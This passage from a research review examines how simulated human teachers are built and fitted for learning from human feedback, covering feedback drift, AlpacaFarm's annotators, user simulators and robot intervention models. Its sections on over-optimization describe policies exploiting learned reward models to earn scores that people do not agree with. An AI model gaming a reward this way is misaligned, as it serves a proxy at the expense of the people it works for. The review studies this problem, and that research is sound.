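| Wording | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

The regret model fit all four control groups better than the return model did. In the last three experiments, both clips in a pair began in the same place, so the start value cancelled out and the models differed only in whether they counted the end value. These results are further evidence that people care about where a clip ends, but the experiments came from much the same research team and used similar grid games.

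Displaying the numbers moved people strongly towards each model. Training also moved them towards each model, but more strongly towards return, which they had started further from. People trained to judge by return did not fully accept the rule, rating their agreement with it at 4.2 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.3 for those trained to judge by regret.

Return training carried over to the spaceship game, but regret training did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out. Participants trained on regret did report more difficulty staying focused.

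Changing the question had a smaller effect, and only the question about immediate outcomes produced a significant shift. Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to random exits, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to consider where the van ended up, including the effect of luck. The answers instead fitted the regret model significantly better than the control group's did.

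The display experiment is the most convincing because it had the largest groups. In the training and wording experiments, the statistical tests treated hundreds of answers as separate observations, although they came from only nine or ten people per group. The researchers also replaced participants who failed checks on their understanding or attention. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 from the control group and 9 of 19 from the return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. The remaining participants may therefore have differed between groups in more than their training.

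Even so, effects of this size would matter to anyone fitting a teacher. In the training experiment, all three groups judged the same pairs of clips under the same reward function. A researcher who modelled each group as a return teacher with a constant mistake rate would estimate, from the match percentages, a rate of about 46% for the control group and 25% for the group trained on return. The group trained on return would seem far more careful, even though it had only learned to apply a different standard.

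A log of human answers should therefore include the exact question, the instructions, any practice, and everything shown on the screen. For example, Cao and colleagues' volunteers could see each clip's return, much as one of the display groups could.

Developers could also train their labellers to behave more like an existing scripted teacher instead of fitting a new one. This could make the scripted teacher more realistic, but the return model would still have its weaknesses. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues learned rewards from the answers of people trained to judge by return, the results were comparatively poor, apparently because the log contained too few clips that ended early. Adding 50 simulated answers about such clips led to near-optimal driving more often.

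## How can a teacher model capture feedback that changes over time?

People can change how they give feedback within a single session, but a teacher model with fixed parameters behaves the same way throughout. The right model depends on why the feedback changes. If a person tires, the model's β should fall over time, and if a person expects more as the agent improves, the model's standard should rise. The evidence for shifting standards includes a controlled experiment in which people praised or punished the same action depending on what the learner had done before.

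### Three causes that look alike

Suppose people's feedback agrees with the ground-truth reward 80% of the time early in a training run and 60% of the time near the end. They may have become tired or bored, or they may be judging the agent against its recent performance, so that behaviour they once praised now disappoints them. The questions may also have become harder, because a skilled agent produces clips that differ only in small details. Only the first two explanations count as drift, since harder questions can lower agreement even if the person has not changed.

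When questions get harder, the resulting drop in accuracy can be mistaken for tiredness. If a person with β = 1.39 compares clips whose returns differ by 1, they pick the better one 80% of the time. When the gap shrinks to 0.3, the same person is right 60% of the time. A researcher who ignores the gaps would conclude that β had fallen to about 0.4. Including each pair's gap in the likelihood prevents this mistake, but clips can also be hard to compare for reasons that the reward does not reflect, such as fast or cluttered movement.

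In a log from a single training run, the time spent labelling, the agent's skill and the difficulty of the questions usually all rise together. No statistical method can reliably separate them afterwards, so the late-training decline in Metcalf and colleagues' study could have several causes. A better design is to record clips from every stage of training beforehand, show them in random order, and repeat some of them. The three explanations then predict different results:

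| Test | The person tires | The standard follows the agent | The questions get harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat an early clip late in the session | More erratic answers | Scores shift in one direction | No change |
| Ask a rested person about late clips | Fewer errors | Depends on what they saw before | Just as many errors |
| Show clips from all stages in random order | Errors rise with time in the session | Scores depend on the preceding clips | Errors rise with the clip's training stage |

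Some repeats should come soon after the original, because people sometimes contradict themselves even when their preferences haven't changed. Contradictions are evidence of drift only if they become more common as the delay grows, or if the answers shift consistently in one direction.

A benchmark designer must also decide whether a change in feedback counts as an error. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, argue that AI systems should take account of legitimate changes in people's moral reasoning and ignore changes caused by inattention or bias. The same distinction applies when a person learns during a session what a good backflip looks like. If this changes their goal, the benchmark's ground-truth reward should change too, but it should stay the same if their feedback changes only because they are tired.

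### The same action, praised or punished

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) avoided the problem of a single training run by scripting the learner. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After each step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward).

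The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares. An alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted path. The dog behaved as described for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the alright path, and the researchers compared the feedback on its first step.

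| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

All three groups judged the same step at the same point in the session, so tiredness or harder questions can't explain the difference. Feedback after bad behaviour differed from feedback in each of the other groups (p < 0.01). The evidence that it was positive is weaker (p < 0.05 on a one-sided test), and individual answers varied widely (standard deviation about 22). Participants had also heard in advance how good their dog was, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly people would form such expectations just from watching.

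Participants probably compared the dog's behavior with the ideal path they had been told to teach, as well as with how it had behaved before. If they had judged only improvement, they would have given the alright dog, which had not changed, a score near zero, but they punished it. They would also have been harshest on the good dog, which had become worse, but feedback for the good and alright dogs did not differ significantly.

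### Teachers with a moving baseline

The simplest model of this behaviour subtracts what the person expects from what the agent achieves. Write v for the value of an action or clip and b for the person's expectation, or baseline. The feedback at step t, and the expectation afterwards, are

$$f_t = v_t-b_t,\qquad b_{t+1}=b_t+\alpha\,(v_t-b_t)$$

The learning rate α sets how quickly a teacher's expectations follow the agent's performance. At α = 0, they stay fixed. If the agent takes an action worth 4, a teacher who expects 2 gives it +2, one who expects 4 gives it 0, and one who expects 6 gives it −2. If a teacher with α = 0.1 starts out expecting 2 and sees twenty actions worth 6, their expectation rises to about 5.5. They then give an action worth 4 about −1.5 instead of +2.

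An algorithm that treats this teacher's scores as the true values of actions can rank them wrongly. Early on, when the person expects 2, an action worth 3 earns +1. Later, when they expect 6, an action worth 5 earns −1. The algorithm then ranks the worse action higher, and collecting more scores in the same order won't correct it. If the person judges both actions at the same moment, the expectation cancels out of the difference. Changing expectations therefore matter for ratings, approvals and corrections, but much less for choices between two clips. They can still affect comparisons through ties and skipped questions. B-Pref includes a simple version of this effect, since its thresholds rise with the agent's average reward.

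MacGlashan and colleagues use a more precise standard, the agent's current policy π. They model feedback as the advantage of action a in state s:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

Q is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes this action and then follows its policy. V is the average Q of the actions available in that state, weighted by how likely the policy is to choose each one. Suppose three actions have Q values of 2, 4 and 6. If the agent almost always takes the worst one, V is about 2, so the feedback for the middle action, Q − V, is about +2. Once the agent almost always takes the best one, V is about 6 and the feedback for the middle action is about −2. Praise for the best action also fades as the agent adopts it, because V approaches that action's Q value. Feedback under the regret model in the previous section doesn't change in this way, because that model compares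 behaviour with the best possible policy, which stays the same throughout training.

The moving baseline is a single number that lags behind the agent's performance, while the advantage uses a separate standard for each state and changes as soon as the policy does. A simulated teacher can read the policy from the program, but people have to infer it from the actions they see. A realistic policy-dependent teacher should therefore estimate the policy from recent behaviour, and a researcher could fit the number of recent actions it uses. The results from the virtual dog experiment suggest adding another parameter for the weight people give to ideal behaviour relative to recent behaviour.

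Whether a simulated teacher's standard is fixed or changes over time can affect which algorithm performs better. TAMER, an algorithm from 2009, learns to predict a person's feedback and takes the action with the highest prediction. It assumes that feedback does not depend on the current policy, so when a teacher stops praising a behaviour that the agent has mastered, TAMER can unlearn it. MacGlashan and colleagues report an example of this on a physical robot. Their algorithm, COACH, treats feedback as an advantage, so fading praise leads to smaller updates. Testing TAMER with a teacher whose scores are fixed would not reveal this weakness. According to *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), TAMER also learns a bad policy from a teacher that reports only the immediate reward, because it assumes that the teacher has already taken future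 rewards into account.

### Do people's real-time scores drift?

The largest relevant log contains the real-time scores from GUIDE's 50 trainers. Zhang and colleagues fitted a network in which the link between the game situation and the score is fixed, although they note that people's criteria often change during training. Ji and Chen (2025) reanalysed the log in *Pref-GUIDE* to look for such changes. They suspected that people first rewarded an agent for exploring and later expected it to head for the goal.

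Researchers used an image-recognition network to turn each short clip into a list of numbers, then placed similar clips near each other on a flat map with a method called t-SNE. When they coloured each clip by its score, neighbouring clips often had very different scores, especially in the two maze games. They also picked eight clips per game from one person's session and matched each with the most similar clip at least 100 steps away. The paired clips looked nearly identical but received very different scores.

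This is good evidence that people were inconsistent, but weak evidence that their scoring drifted over time. The colours on the map show scores, not times, so random slips would produce the same picture. The t-SNE method also distorts distances, and two clips that an image-recognition network represents similarly may differ in something that matters to a person, such as whether the agent has just turned away from the treasure. The matched pairs take time into account, but there are only 24, all from one person, and Ji and Chen compared them by eye. They did not check whether similar clips a few seconds apart had more similar scores than those further apart.

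For a better test, a researcher could use the same log to take every pair of similar clips scored by one person and plot the squared difference in score against the time between them. Suppose random errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 on GUIDE's scale from −1 to 1. The average squared difference will then be 0.08, however far apart in time the clips are. If the person's scores for similar clips also shift by 0.4 over the session, the average rises to 0.24 for the pairs furthest apart. The direction of the shift would show whether the person had become stricter or more lenient, but not whether they were reacting to the agent or to time spent on the task.

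### How Pref-GUIDE works around drift

Ji and Chen's method, Pref-GUIDE, relies on the idea that a person's standard barely changes within a few seconds. It groups ten consecutive scored clips into a five-second window and compares every clip with every other, which gives 45 pairs. The clip with the higher score is preferred, unless the scores differ by less than 5% of the total range, in which case the pair is a tie. The window then moves forward by one clip. Pref-GUIDE trains a reward model for each person on these preferences, using the Bradley-Terry formula.

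A second version combines the evaluators. All 50 reward models vote on each pair, where a near tie counts as half a vote, and the average vote becomes the label. If 35 models score clip A higher and 15 score clip B higher, the label is 0.7. A final reward model learns from these labels.

In each experiment, the person first guided the agent for five or ten minutes. The agent then trained without them for another 15 minutes on bowling or 50 minutes on the maze games, using rewards from either Pref-GUIDE or GUIDE's network, which predicts raw scores. With the 15 people who scored highest on cognitive tests, the individual version beat GUIDE on all three games. With all 50 people, it did slightly worse than GUIDE on the treasure game. The voting version did best in every case, and on both maze games it also beat a reward that experts designed by hand.

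Ji and Chen also made pairs from the whole session to test whether the short windows mattered. Agents trained on these pairs did worse, which is stronger evidence of drift than the maps are. If scores contained only random slips, comparisons across the session should have been at least as useful, because they cover more varied behaviour. But the test included only the top 15 evaluators, and it can't show what caused any drift. People may have changed their expectations, or they may have let the mouse rest in a different part of the on-screen window for a while.

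Pref-GUIDE removes drift from the training data, whereas a simulated teacher needs to reproduce it. A researcher could use the same idea to model drift, first fitting the value of each clip to differences between scores within short windows, where the baseline cancels. Subtracting these values from the raw scores would then estimate the baseline over time, up to a constant. Fitting the baseline separately for each person would preserve differences between people that voting averages away.

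### A reliability that varies with time

A tired person may keep the same standard but apply it less reliably. The simplest teacher of this kind keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but makes β decline at a constant percentage rate:

$$\beta_t=\beta_0e^{-kt}$$

A positive k represents tiring and a negative k represents learning. If β falls from 1.39 to 0.69, accuracy at a gap of 1 falls from 80% to 67%. This drop of 0.7 could easily be missed in one person, because with 50 answers before it and 50 after, the difference between the two estimates of β has a standard error of about 0.46. Pooling data from many people makes the average trend clearer but can hide people who change suddenly.

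The best record of individual people becoming less accurate over time comes from image labelling. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) analysed a log in which 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small pictures into ten categories. Eighteen workers became more than 10 percentage points less accurate in the second half of the session. Other workers stayed accurate on the same pictures, so harder pictures were not the cause. If every worker had the average accuracy of 94.9% throughout, chance would produce about one drop this large. Less accurate workers' scores vary more, so chance may explain a few more of the drops, but probably not all 18.

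Large declines were therefore rare in this short, easy task, and they did not follow a smooth curve. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures, then got much worse. Another fell to about 15% accuracy for a while, then recovered. Random clicking would give 10%, so this worker had probably stopped looking at the pictures. Such a lapse affects easy questions as well as hard ones, so a mistake rate that changes over time describes it better than a falling β. Declines may be larger in demanding work. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose rate of correctly clearing healthy mammograms fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning.

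Mou and colleagues built simulated experts from the accuracy curves of three workers whose accuracy drifted over time. They used these to test systems that decide which pictures to classify themselves and which to give to a person. A system that tracked the expert's reliability over time beat one that ignored time by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points with the three experts. When the researchers replayed the workers' actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the smallest could be due to chance. A simulated expert with constant accuracy would probably have hidden most of this advantage, because the system would have had no drift to track.

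This result is encouraging for fitted teachers, but the test was easy. The researchers derived the curves from the same answers they later replayed, and they had chosen the three workers for their clear drift. The workers were also sorting pictures with known answers, not judging an agent that learned from them.

### Delay, silence and people who leave

Real-time feedback also arrives late, and sometimes not at all. In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) set the delay and response rate by hand for simulated teachers in a maze and a taxi game. Feedback arrived immediately with probability 0.3, one step late with probability 0.6, and two steps late with probability 0.1. A separate parameter set the probability that the teacher responded at all, and in some experiments the teacher stopped giving feedback after 30 episodes.

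These settings affected how the algorithms compared. In the maze, adding feedback directly to the task's reward helped when feedback was immediate, but when it was delayed, this did about as well as ignoring feedback. Deep TAMER, which learns only from feedback, did especially badly when feedback was infrequent and stopped improving once the teacher left. The paper's own method, which combines feedback with the task's reward, did best.

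Researchers could instead estimate each of these hand-set values from timed logs. For delays, they can measure how long people take to react to sudden events. *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (2017) found a lag of about 0.66 seconds among 13 people controlling a robot. Its simulated teacher had a fixed chance of responding, and the teacher's feedback was spread much more evenly over the task than people's was.

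In a teacher model, the chance of a response should depend on what the agent is doing. Trainers often give less feedback as an agent improves, perhaps because they are tired or see nothing left to correct. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes earlier work in which an agent deliberately behaved worse whenever feedback slowed down, and its trainers responded more, which tiredness alone would not explain. Trainers might also leave when the agent has mastered the task or seems hopeless. Fitting this behaviour requires logs of abandoned sessions as well as finished ones.

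## Do teachers fitted to human comparisons rank algorithms as people do?

Nobody seems to have published a direct test for robotics. To run one, a researcher would fit a teacher to a log of people's comparisons of behaviour clips, rerun a benchmark such as B-Pref with that teacher, and train the same algorithms on labels from people. The fitted teacher would be worth having if it produced a ranking of the algorithms closer to the human one than Lee and colleagues' hand-set teachers did.

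Some robotics papers come close to testing whether fitted teachers rank algorithms as people do. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits a reward model to preferences between robot trajectories and to the reasons behind them, but uses the model to train a robot, not to compare algorithms. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* has human and scripted labels for the same datasets, but compares results from the two only for its own method. Switching from scripted to human labels lowered that method's score from 108.1 to 90.8 on one walking dataset and raised it from 105.7 to 109.3 on a hopping one.

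The closest evidence comes from language models, where researchers have compared learning methods under simulated and human labels. The simulated annotators ranked the methods almost as people did, but only a few methods were compared, and the annotators weren't fitted to human data in the full sense.

### AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built AlpacaFarm, a test bed for methods that improve a language model by learning from comparisons of two responses to an instruction. They ran the whole process twice, once with simulated labels and judges and once with human ones.

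Each of the 13 simulated annotators was an existing language model with its own prompt. Five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The prompts differed in their worked examples and answer formats, and two included an instruction to favor long or short responses. This variety imitated disagreement between people. To imitate one person's inconsistency, the researchers also reversed 25% of the training labels at random, which is B-Pref's mistake step with ε = 0.25.

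Without the flips, the pool of simulated annotators matched the majority vote of three people on 65% of pairs, while another person matched it on 66%. People preferred the longer response 62% of the time, and the pool did so 64% of the time. Variability, the rate at which one annotation differs from the majority of three others, was 0.35 for people, 0.26 for the pool without flips, 0.43 for the pool with flips, and only 0.10 for a single GPT-4 prompt.

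The researchers calibrated these annotators to human data without training any model's weights on it. They wrote prompts, compared the results with people's labels, and picked a flip rate from a short list, so the pool falls somewhere between a scripted teacher and a fitted one.

Newer models have not changed the agreement figure much. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), a language-model judge matched 68% of about 155,000 human choices between chatbot responses. This isn't strictly comparable with the earlier figure, because each of the newer labels came from one person instead of a majority vote. Still, if people match each other only about two-thirds of the time, a better judge could raise the figure only slightly.

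### How the two rankings compared

Every method started from the same model, a version of LLaMA 7B trained on 10,000 demonstrations ("SFT 10k" in the table). That model wrote pairs of responses to another 10,000 instructions, which the simulated annotators and a group of crowd workers labelled separately. Four methods then learned from each set of labels:

- **PPO** fits a reward model to the labels and trains the language model on it by reinforcement learning.
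- **Best-of-1024** writes 1,024 responses and returns the one with the highest predicted reward.
- **Expert iteration** trains the language model on responses selected in this way.
- **Binary FeedME** uses no reward model and trains on the preferred response in each pair.

The score is the percentage of 805 test instructions on which the judges preferred a system's response to one from Davinci003. Each score has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points.

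| System | Learned from the labels? | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | No | 79.0 | 69.8 |
| ChatGPT | No | 61.4 | 52.9 |
| PPO | Yes | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best-of-1024 | Yes | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration | Yes | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| SFT 52k | No | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| SFT 10k | No | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Binary FeedME | Yes | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| Davinci001 | No | 24.4 | 32.5 |
| LLaMA 7B | No | 11.3 | 6.5 |

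The Spearman correlation between the human and simulated rankings is 0.98. The rankings disagree on two pairs: people preferred SFT 10k to SFT 52k, a version trained on more demonstrations, and PPO to ChatGPT. Dubois and colleagues do not count either reversal as a major mistake, and the human differences are small enough to be chance. But the simulated judges favored ChatGPT over PPO by almost 15 points, a much larger gap than in the human comparisons.

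The correlation of 0.98 is weaker evidence about learning algorithms than it seems, because it includes GPT-4, ChatGPT, Davinci001 and the original LLaMA. These models did not learn anything in the experiment, and their scores are spread widely enough to make a high correlation easy to get. Among the six systems that the researchers trained themselves, the correlation is 0.94. Only four of those six learned from preference labels. These four ranked in the same order with simulated teachers as with people, which would happen by chance once in 24 tries.

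Three other methods have no human result. The researchers dropped two, Quark and binary reward conditioning, because both did badly during development. This design would not have revealed it if the simulated labels had underrated a method that works well with people. The third method, DPO, tied with PPO in simulation.

The selection of crowd workers may also have biased the human labels slightly toward the simulator. The researchers kept the 16 of 34 workers whose labels matched the researchers' own more than 70% of the time, and later removed one whose answers matched GPT-4's only about half the time. Some settings also did not carry over from simulation. PPO includes a penalty for straying from the starting model, and the best weight for it was 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones, although this weight also depends on the scale of the learned reward.

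### Over-optimization with and without noise

A reward model is estimated from limited labels, so a policy that trains against it for long enough will find responses that it scores too highly. Researchers call this over-optimization. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people liked a model's summaries more after light training against a reward model and less after heavy training. Eventually, people liked the summaries with higher predicted rewards less.

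Dubois and colleagues tested whether their simulated annotators would produce the same pattern as people. They trained PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration with increasing amounts of optimization, using labels from people, from the noisy pool of simulated annotators, and from a single GPT-4 prompt. Win rates rose and then fell with human labels and with the noisy pool, but did not fall with the single prompt. Best-of-1024 also scored much higher than PPO with the single prompt, whereas PPO scored higher with people.

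The single prompt matched people's choices on individual pairs more often than the noisy pool did, but it was a worse guide to which method to choose. A researcher who selected a simulated teacher by its label accuracy would therefore have picked the wrong one for comparing methods.

Further tests with best-of-n separated the effect of label flips from that of using 13 annotators. Without flips, win rates kept rising with both the single prompt and the 13 annotators. Adding flips to either produced over-optimization, so most of the effect came from the flips, though it was strongest when they were combined with the 13 annotators.

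This is weaker support for the simulator than it first appears, because the researchers tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% and chose the smallest one that caused over-optimization. For a stricter test, they could have estimated the rate from people's repeated answers and then checked whether over-optimization followed.

Realistic noise also makes the simulated teacher less effective for training. When people judged the results, a PPO model trained on the noisy pool won 43% of comparisons with Davinci003, about the same as the model it started from (44%). Training on the single GPT-4 prompt gave 50%, and training on human labels gave 55%. Researchers can use the noisy pool to choose a method, but they should then retrain on human labels.

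### Teachers trained on human preferences

Other work trains the teacher on human comparisons. The teacher is usually a "gold" reward model, a network fitted to human choices that then labels comparisons in place of people. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a gold model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses for training smaller reward models, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. This gold model is an oracle teacher whose reward function comes from human data.

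Other papers sample each label using the Bradley-Terry formula, which makes the teacher Boltzmann-rational with a learned reward. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (2024) did this for summaries with a gold model that predicted 73.6% of held-out human choices correctly. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) used a gold model for both labelling and evaluation, but acknowledged that it is not the real ground truth. None of these designs shows whether people would rank the methods in the same order, because the same network supplies the labels and the scores.

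*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (March 2026), the most ambitious example, compares four ways of learning from the choices of the large Gemini-based teacher described earlier. Offline RLHF, the simplest, collects every label on responses from the starting model before training begins. Periodic RLHF collects new labels at intervals on responses from an improved model, and online RLHF updates its models after every batch of 64 questions. The fourth, information-directed exploration, also generates 16 responses to each prompt and has the teacher choose between the two for which the reward model's prediction of the choice is most uncertain.

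All three alternatives beat offline RLHF. Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline RLHF with 200,000. The paper also projects a 1,000-fold gain in data efficiency at a million choices, but this comes from extending fitted curves well past the data.

The paper does not report checking its ranking of the algorithms against human raters. It scored each model by the fitted teacher's probability of preferring that model's responses to a baseline's, averaged over 1,000 new prompts. The researchers also developed all four algorithms by trial and error in this setting, so the winning design may suit this teacher better than human raters. If people are more erratic on uncertain pairs than the Bradley-Terry formula implies, an algorithm that seeks out those pairs will lose some of its advantage.

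The formula may also be too simple. A Bradley-Terry teacher that usually prefers A to B and B to C must also usually prefer A to C. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that human choices break this rule, especially when researchers pool answers from different groups. They note that learned Bradley-Terry models predict only about 70% of choices correctly, though ordinary inconsistency in people's choices could explain much of the error.

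An alternative to scoring each response separately is a network that reads both together and predicts the choice directly. Compared with a scoring network trained from the same starting model on the same data, it raised accuracy on a benchmark's reasoning questions from 74.2% to 80.7% for a small model and from 87.8% to 94.8% for a larger one. Accuracy on the benchmark's other questions changed little. A teacher of this kind could reproduce cycles in people's preferences, but a benchmark that used it would have no reward function to score algorithms against.

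### Simulated users trained on real conversations

Researchers also fit models to what people write to chatbots. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) compared a language model prompted to play a user with one trained on real users' messages. They trained one assistant in conversation with each. Other language models judged the assistants and supplied the rewards, so the simulated users provided the conversation but not the feedback.

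In a study of writing tasks, 283 people compared the assistants. The assistant trained with the fitted user won 58% of comparisons with the starting assistant and 57% with the one trained on role-play. The role-play assistant won 51% of comparisons with the starting assistant, which is not a detectable improvement.

The researchers also scored the assistants in simulated conversations. The table gives the judges' average scores, out of 100, for conversations with the role-playing user and with another fitted user, which was trained on separate conversations that none of the assistants had seen.

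| Simulated user in the test | Starting assistant | Trained with role-play | Trained with fitted user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fitted, separate data | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants score almost the same with the role-playing user, but the difference between them is clear with the fitted user, as it was with people. However, the role-play assistant scored 20 points above the starting assistant in the first row and about 12 points above it in the second, an improvement that people did not notice. The model judges may be responsible, since the assistants were trained to score well with such judges, and a realistic simulated user cannot correct a judge's faulty criteria.

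This is some of the best evidence that fitting a simulator to people changes what a researcher would conclude. But every assistant learned with the same algorithm, so the evidence is about the choice of training partner.

In October, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulated users to rate the assistant as well as write messages to it, in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*. Before each message, their simulator writes a private assessment with a thought, a reaction and a rating from 1 to 5. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the assessments used for training by reading real conversations and inferring what the user had probably thought, so the simulator learned another model's interpretation of people's feedback.

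They tested whether the simulator produced complaints when real users had complained. The F1 score combines the share of real complaints that the simulator reproduced with the share of its complaints that matched real ones, and a perfect score is 100. They also compared its ratings with people's ratings in a separate set of 909 conversations. The "prompted" models in the table are the same size but received only instructions to act like a user.

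| Model size | Complaints (F1): prompted / trained | Correlation with human ratings: prompted / trained |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 57 / 69 | 0.24 / 0.38 |
| 12 billion | 67 / 73 | 0.30 / 0.40 |
| 27 billion | 72 / 70 | 0.34 / 0.38 |

Training helped the two smaller models. It made the largest model slightly worse at timing its complaints, and the improvement in its ratings was not statistically significant. Gemini scored 79 on complaints with only a prompt, but it was also used to identify which real and simulated messages were complaints.

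A correlation of about 0.4 is modest, but part of the shortfall comes from disagreement among the human raters. The ratings come from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025). When two people in that study worked on the same type of document topic with the same assistant, 42% of the pairs gave ratings more than one point apart on a ten-point scale.

Naous and colleagues then trained small assistants on the simulator's ratings. These assistants met 41.4% of the requirements on a checklist benchmark, compared with 40.5% for assistants trained on a prompted simulator's ratings and 28.8% before training. A language model, not people, checked the requirements. Using the simulator's ratings saved more than half the computation a separate judge would have used. The experiment used only one learning algorithm, so it can't show how several would rank.

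Rankings of finished assistants are easier to compare with human rankings. Dou and colleagues prompted simulators with detailed profiles of real users, and the simulators' rankings had Spearman correlations with people's of 0.77 for maths tutoring and 0.70 for writing documents. In *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark of emotional support, two simulators from different companies produced rankings that correlated at 0.93 with each other but only at 0.82 and 0.70 with the human ranking. Simulators can share errors, so agreement between them cannot replace a comparison with people.

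### What carries over to robotics

The lesson about noise probably applies to robotics too, because robots also learn from reward models that they can exploit. In both fields, a simulated teacher can match people's labels fairly well, and a researcher who relies on it can still be wrong about which algorithm is best.

The method of building the teacher transfers less well to robotics. Language models are trained on so much human writing that a prompt alone gets them close to human agreement on text. Their training data has no comparable record of how people judge a robot's gait, and the vision models that Li and colleagues tried made systematic errors even on a pole-balancing task. Training a network on people's answers instead would take far more data than robotics has. The chatbot logs contain hundreds of thousands of conversations, while most sets of robot comparisons contain between 100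 and 2,000 labels. That is enough to fit a few parameters such as β and ε, but probably not a large network, and few of the labels come from any one person.

Algorithms that choose their own questions create another difficulty. All the methods in AlpacaFarm learned from the same pairs, so the researchers had to buy only one set of human labels, for about $3,000. In B-Pref, each run selects pairs from its own behaviour, so people would have to answer new questions for every run. The fitted teacher also has to compare clips unlike those it was fitted to. Suh and colleagues describe the same problem for chatbots, where a simulated user must stay realistic as the assistant changes.

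Researchers could avoid both difficulties by starting with offline algorithms, which learn from a fixed set of clips. The crowd labels that Yuan and colleagues collected for Uni-RLHF would allow a first direct test with little extra work. A researcher could fit a teacher to the labels on some pairs, use it to label the others, and train the same six combinations of reward model and learning algorithm on the teacher's labels. A good fitted teacher should produce a ranking much closer to the one from crowd labels than the error-free scripted teacher did. In particular, it should reproduce the drop from first place to fifth of TD3BC with the plain reward model.

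## Do teachers fitted to human corrections rank algorithms as people do?

In what seems to be the only direct test on robots, a simulated teacher fitted to records of people correcting a robot ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as real people did, while two simpler teachers did not. However, three of the six algorithms were closely related and two barely learned anything, so the perfect match is weaker evidence than it sounds.

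### When to take over, and what to do next

A person supervising a robot decides when to take control and then how to move the robot. A simulated teacher needs a model of each decision. The timing model gives the probability of an intervention at each moment, and the corrective policy picks the actions until control returns to the robot.

Most work on simulated interventions concerns timing. The simplest teacher takes over at random, with the same probability at every step. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, used this as a baseline for a rule that depends on how bad the robot's current action is:

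$$P(\text{intervention})=\begin{cases}p & \text{if } Q(s,a_{\text{person}})>Q(s,a_{\text{robot}})+\delta\\ 1-p & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Q is the total reward expected after an action, according to a reference value function. The threshold δ sets how large a mistake the teacher tolerates, and p is close to 1, for example 0.95. Suppose δ is 1 and the person's action is worth 5. If the robot's action is worth 3.5, the teacher takes over with probability 0.95. If it is worth 4.5, the probability is 0.05. Over 20 acceptable steps, the teacher therefore has a 64% chance of interrupting at least once.

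The value function can belong to a better policy than the one that supplies the corrections. This lets the rule represent someone who can see that a robot is doing badly but can't do much better themselves.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, start from the fact that people usually have to take over before they see the robot's next action. Their simulated person therefore compares their own action with what they expect the robot to do:

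$$P(\text{intervention})=\Phi\big(Q(s,a_{\text{person}})-\bar Q_{\text{expected}}(s)-c\big)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, so the rule is a probit model. The second term is the average value of the actions the person expects from the robot, and c is the effort of taking over. Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a robot arm moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter. If the person's own action is worth 5, the expected robot action 3 and the effort 1, the probability of an intervention is Φ(1), or 84%. A collision matters less with a plastic jar, and if that raises the expected value to 4.5, the probability falls to 31%.

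After taking over, the simulated person chooses actions by the Boltzmann formula, so better actions are more likely. Korkmaz and Bıyık set c by hand to keep interventions below 30% of steps. In their study with ten people and a real robot arm, participants intervened 30–40% of the time. The model predicted these interventions better than both a neural network trained on earlier rounds and a baseline that always predicted no intervention. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, object that this work does not evaluate whether the model reflects how people decide.

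Both timing rules depend only on the present moment. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge this as a limitation, because someone may wait to see whether the robot recovers. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) uses a rule that triggers an intervention once accumulated errors pass a threshold, so a higher threshold means a later intervention. Wang and colleagues fitted a neural network to the timing of real physical corrections, using seven features of the robot's motion over time. They wanted to infer a person's goal from the timing and did not use the network to compare algorithms.

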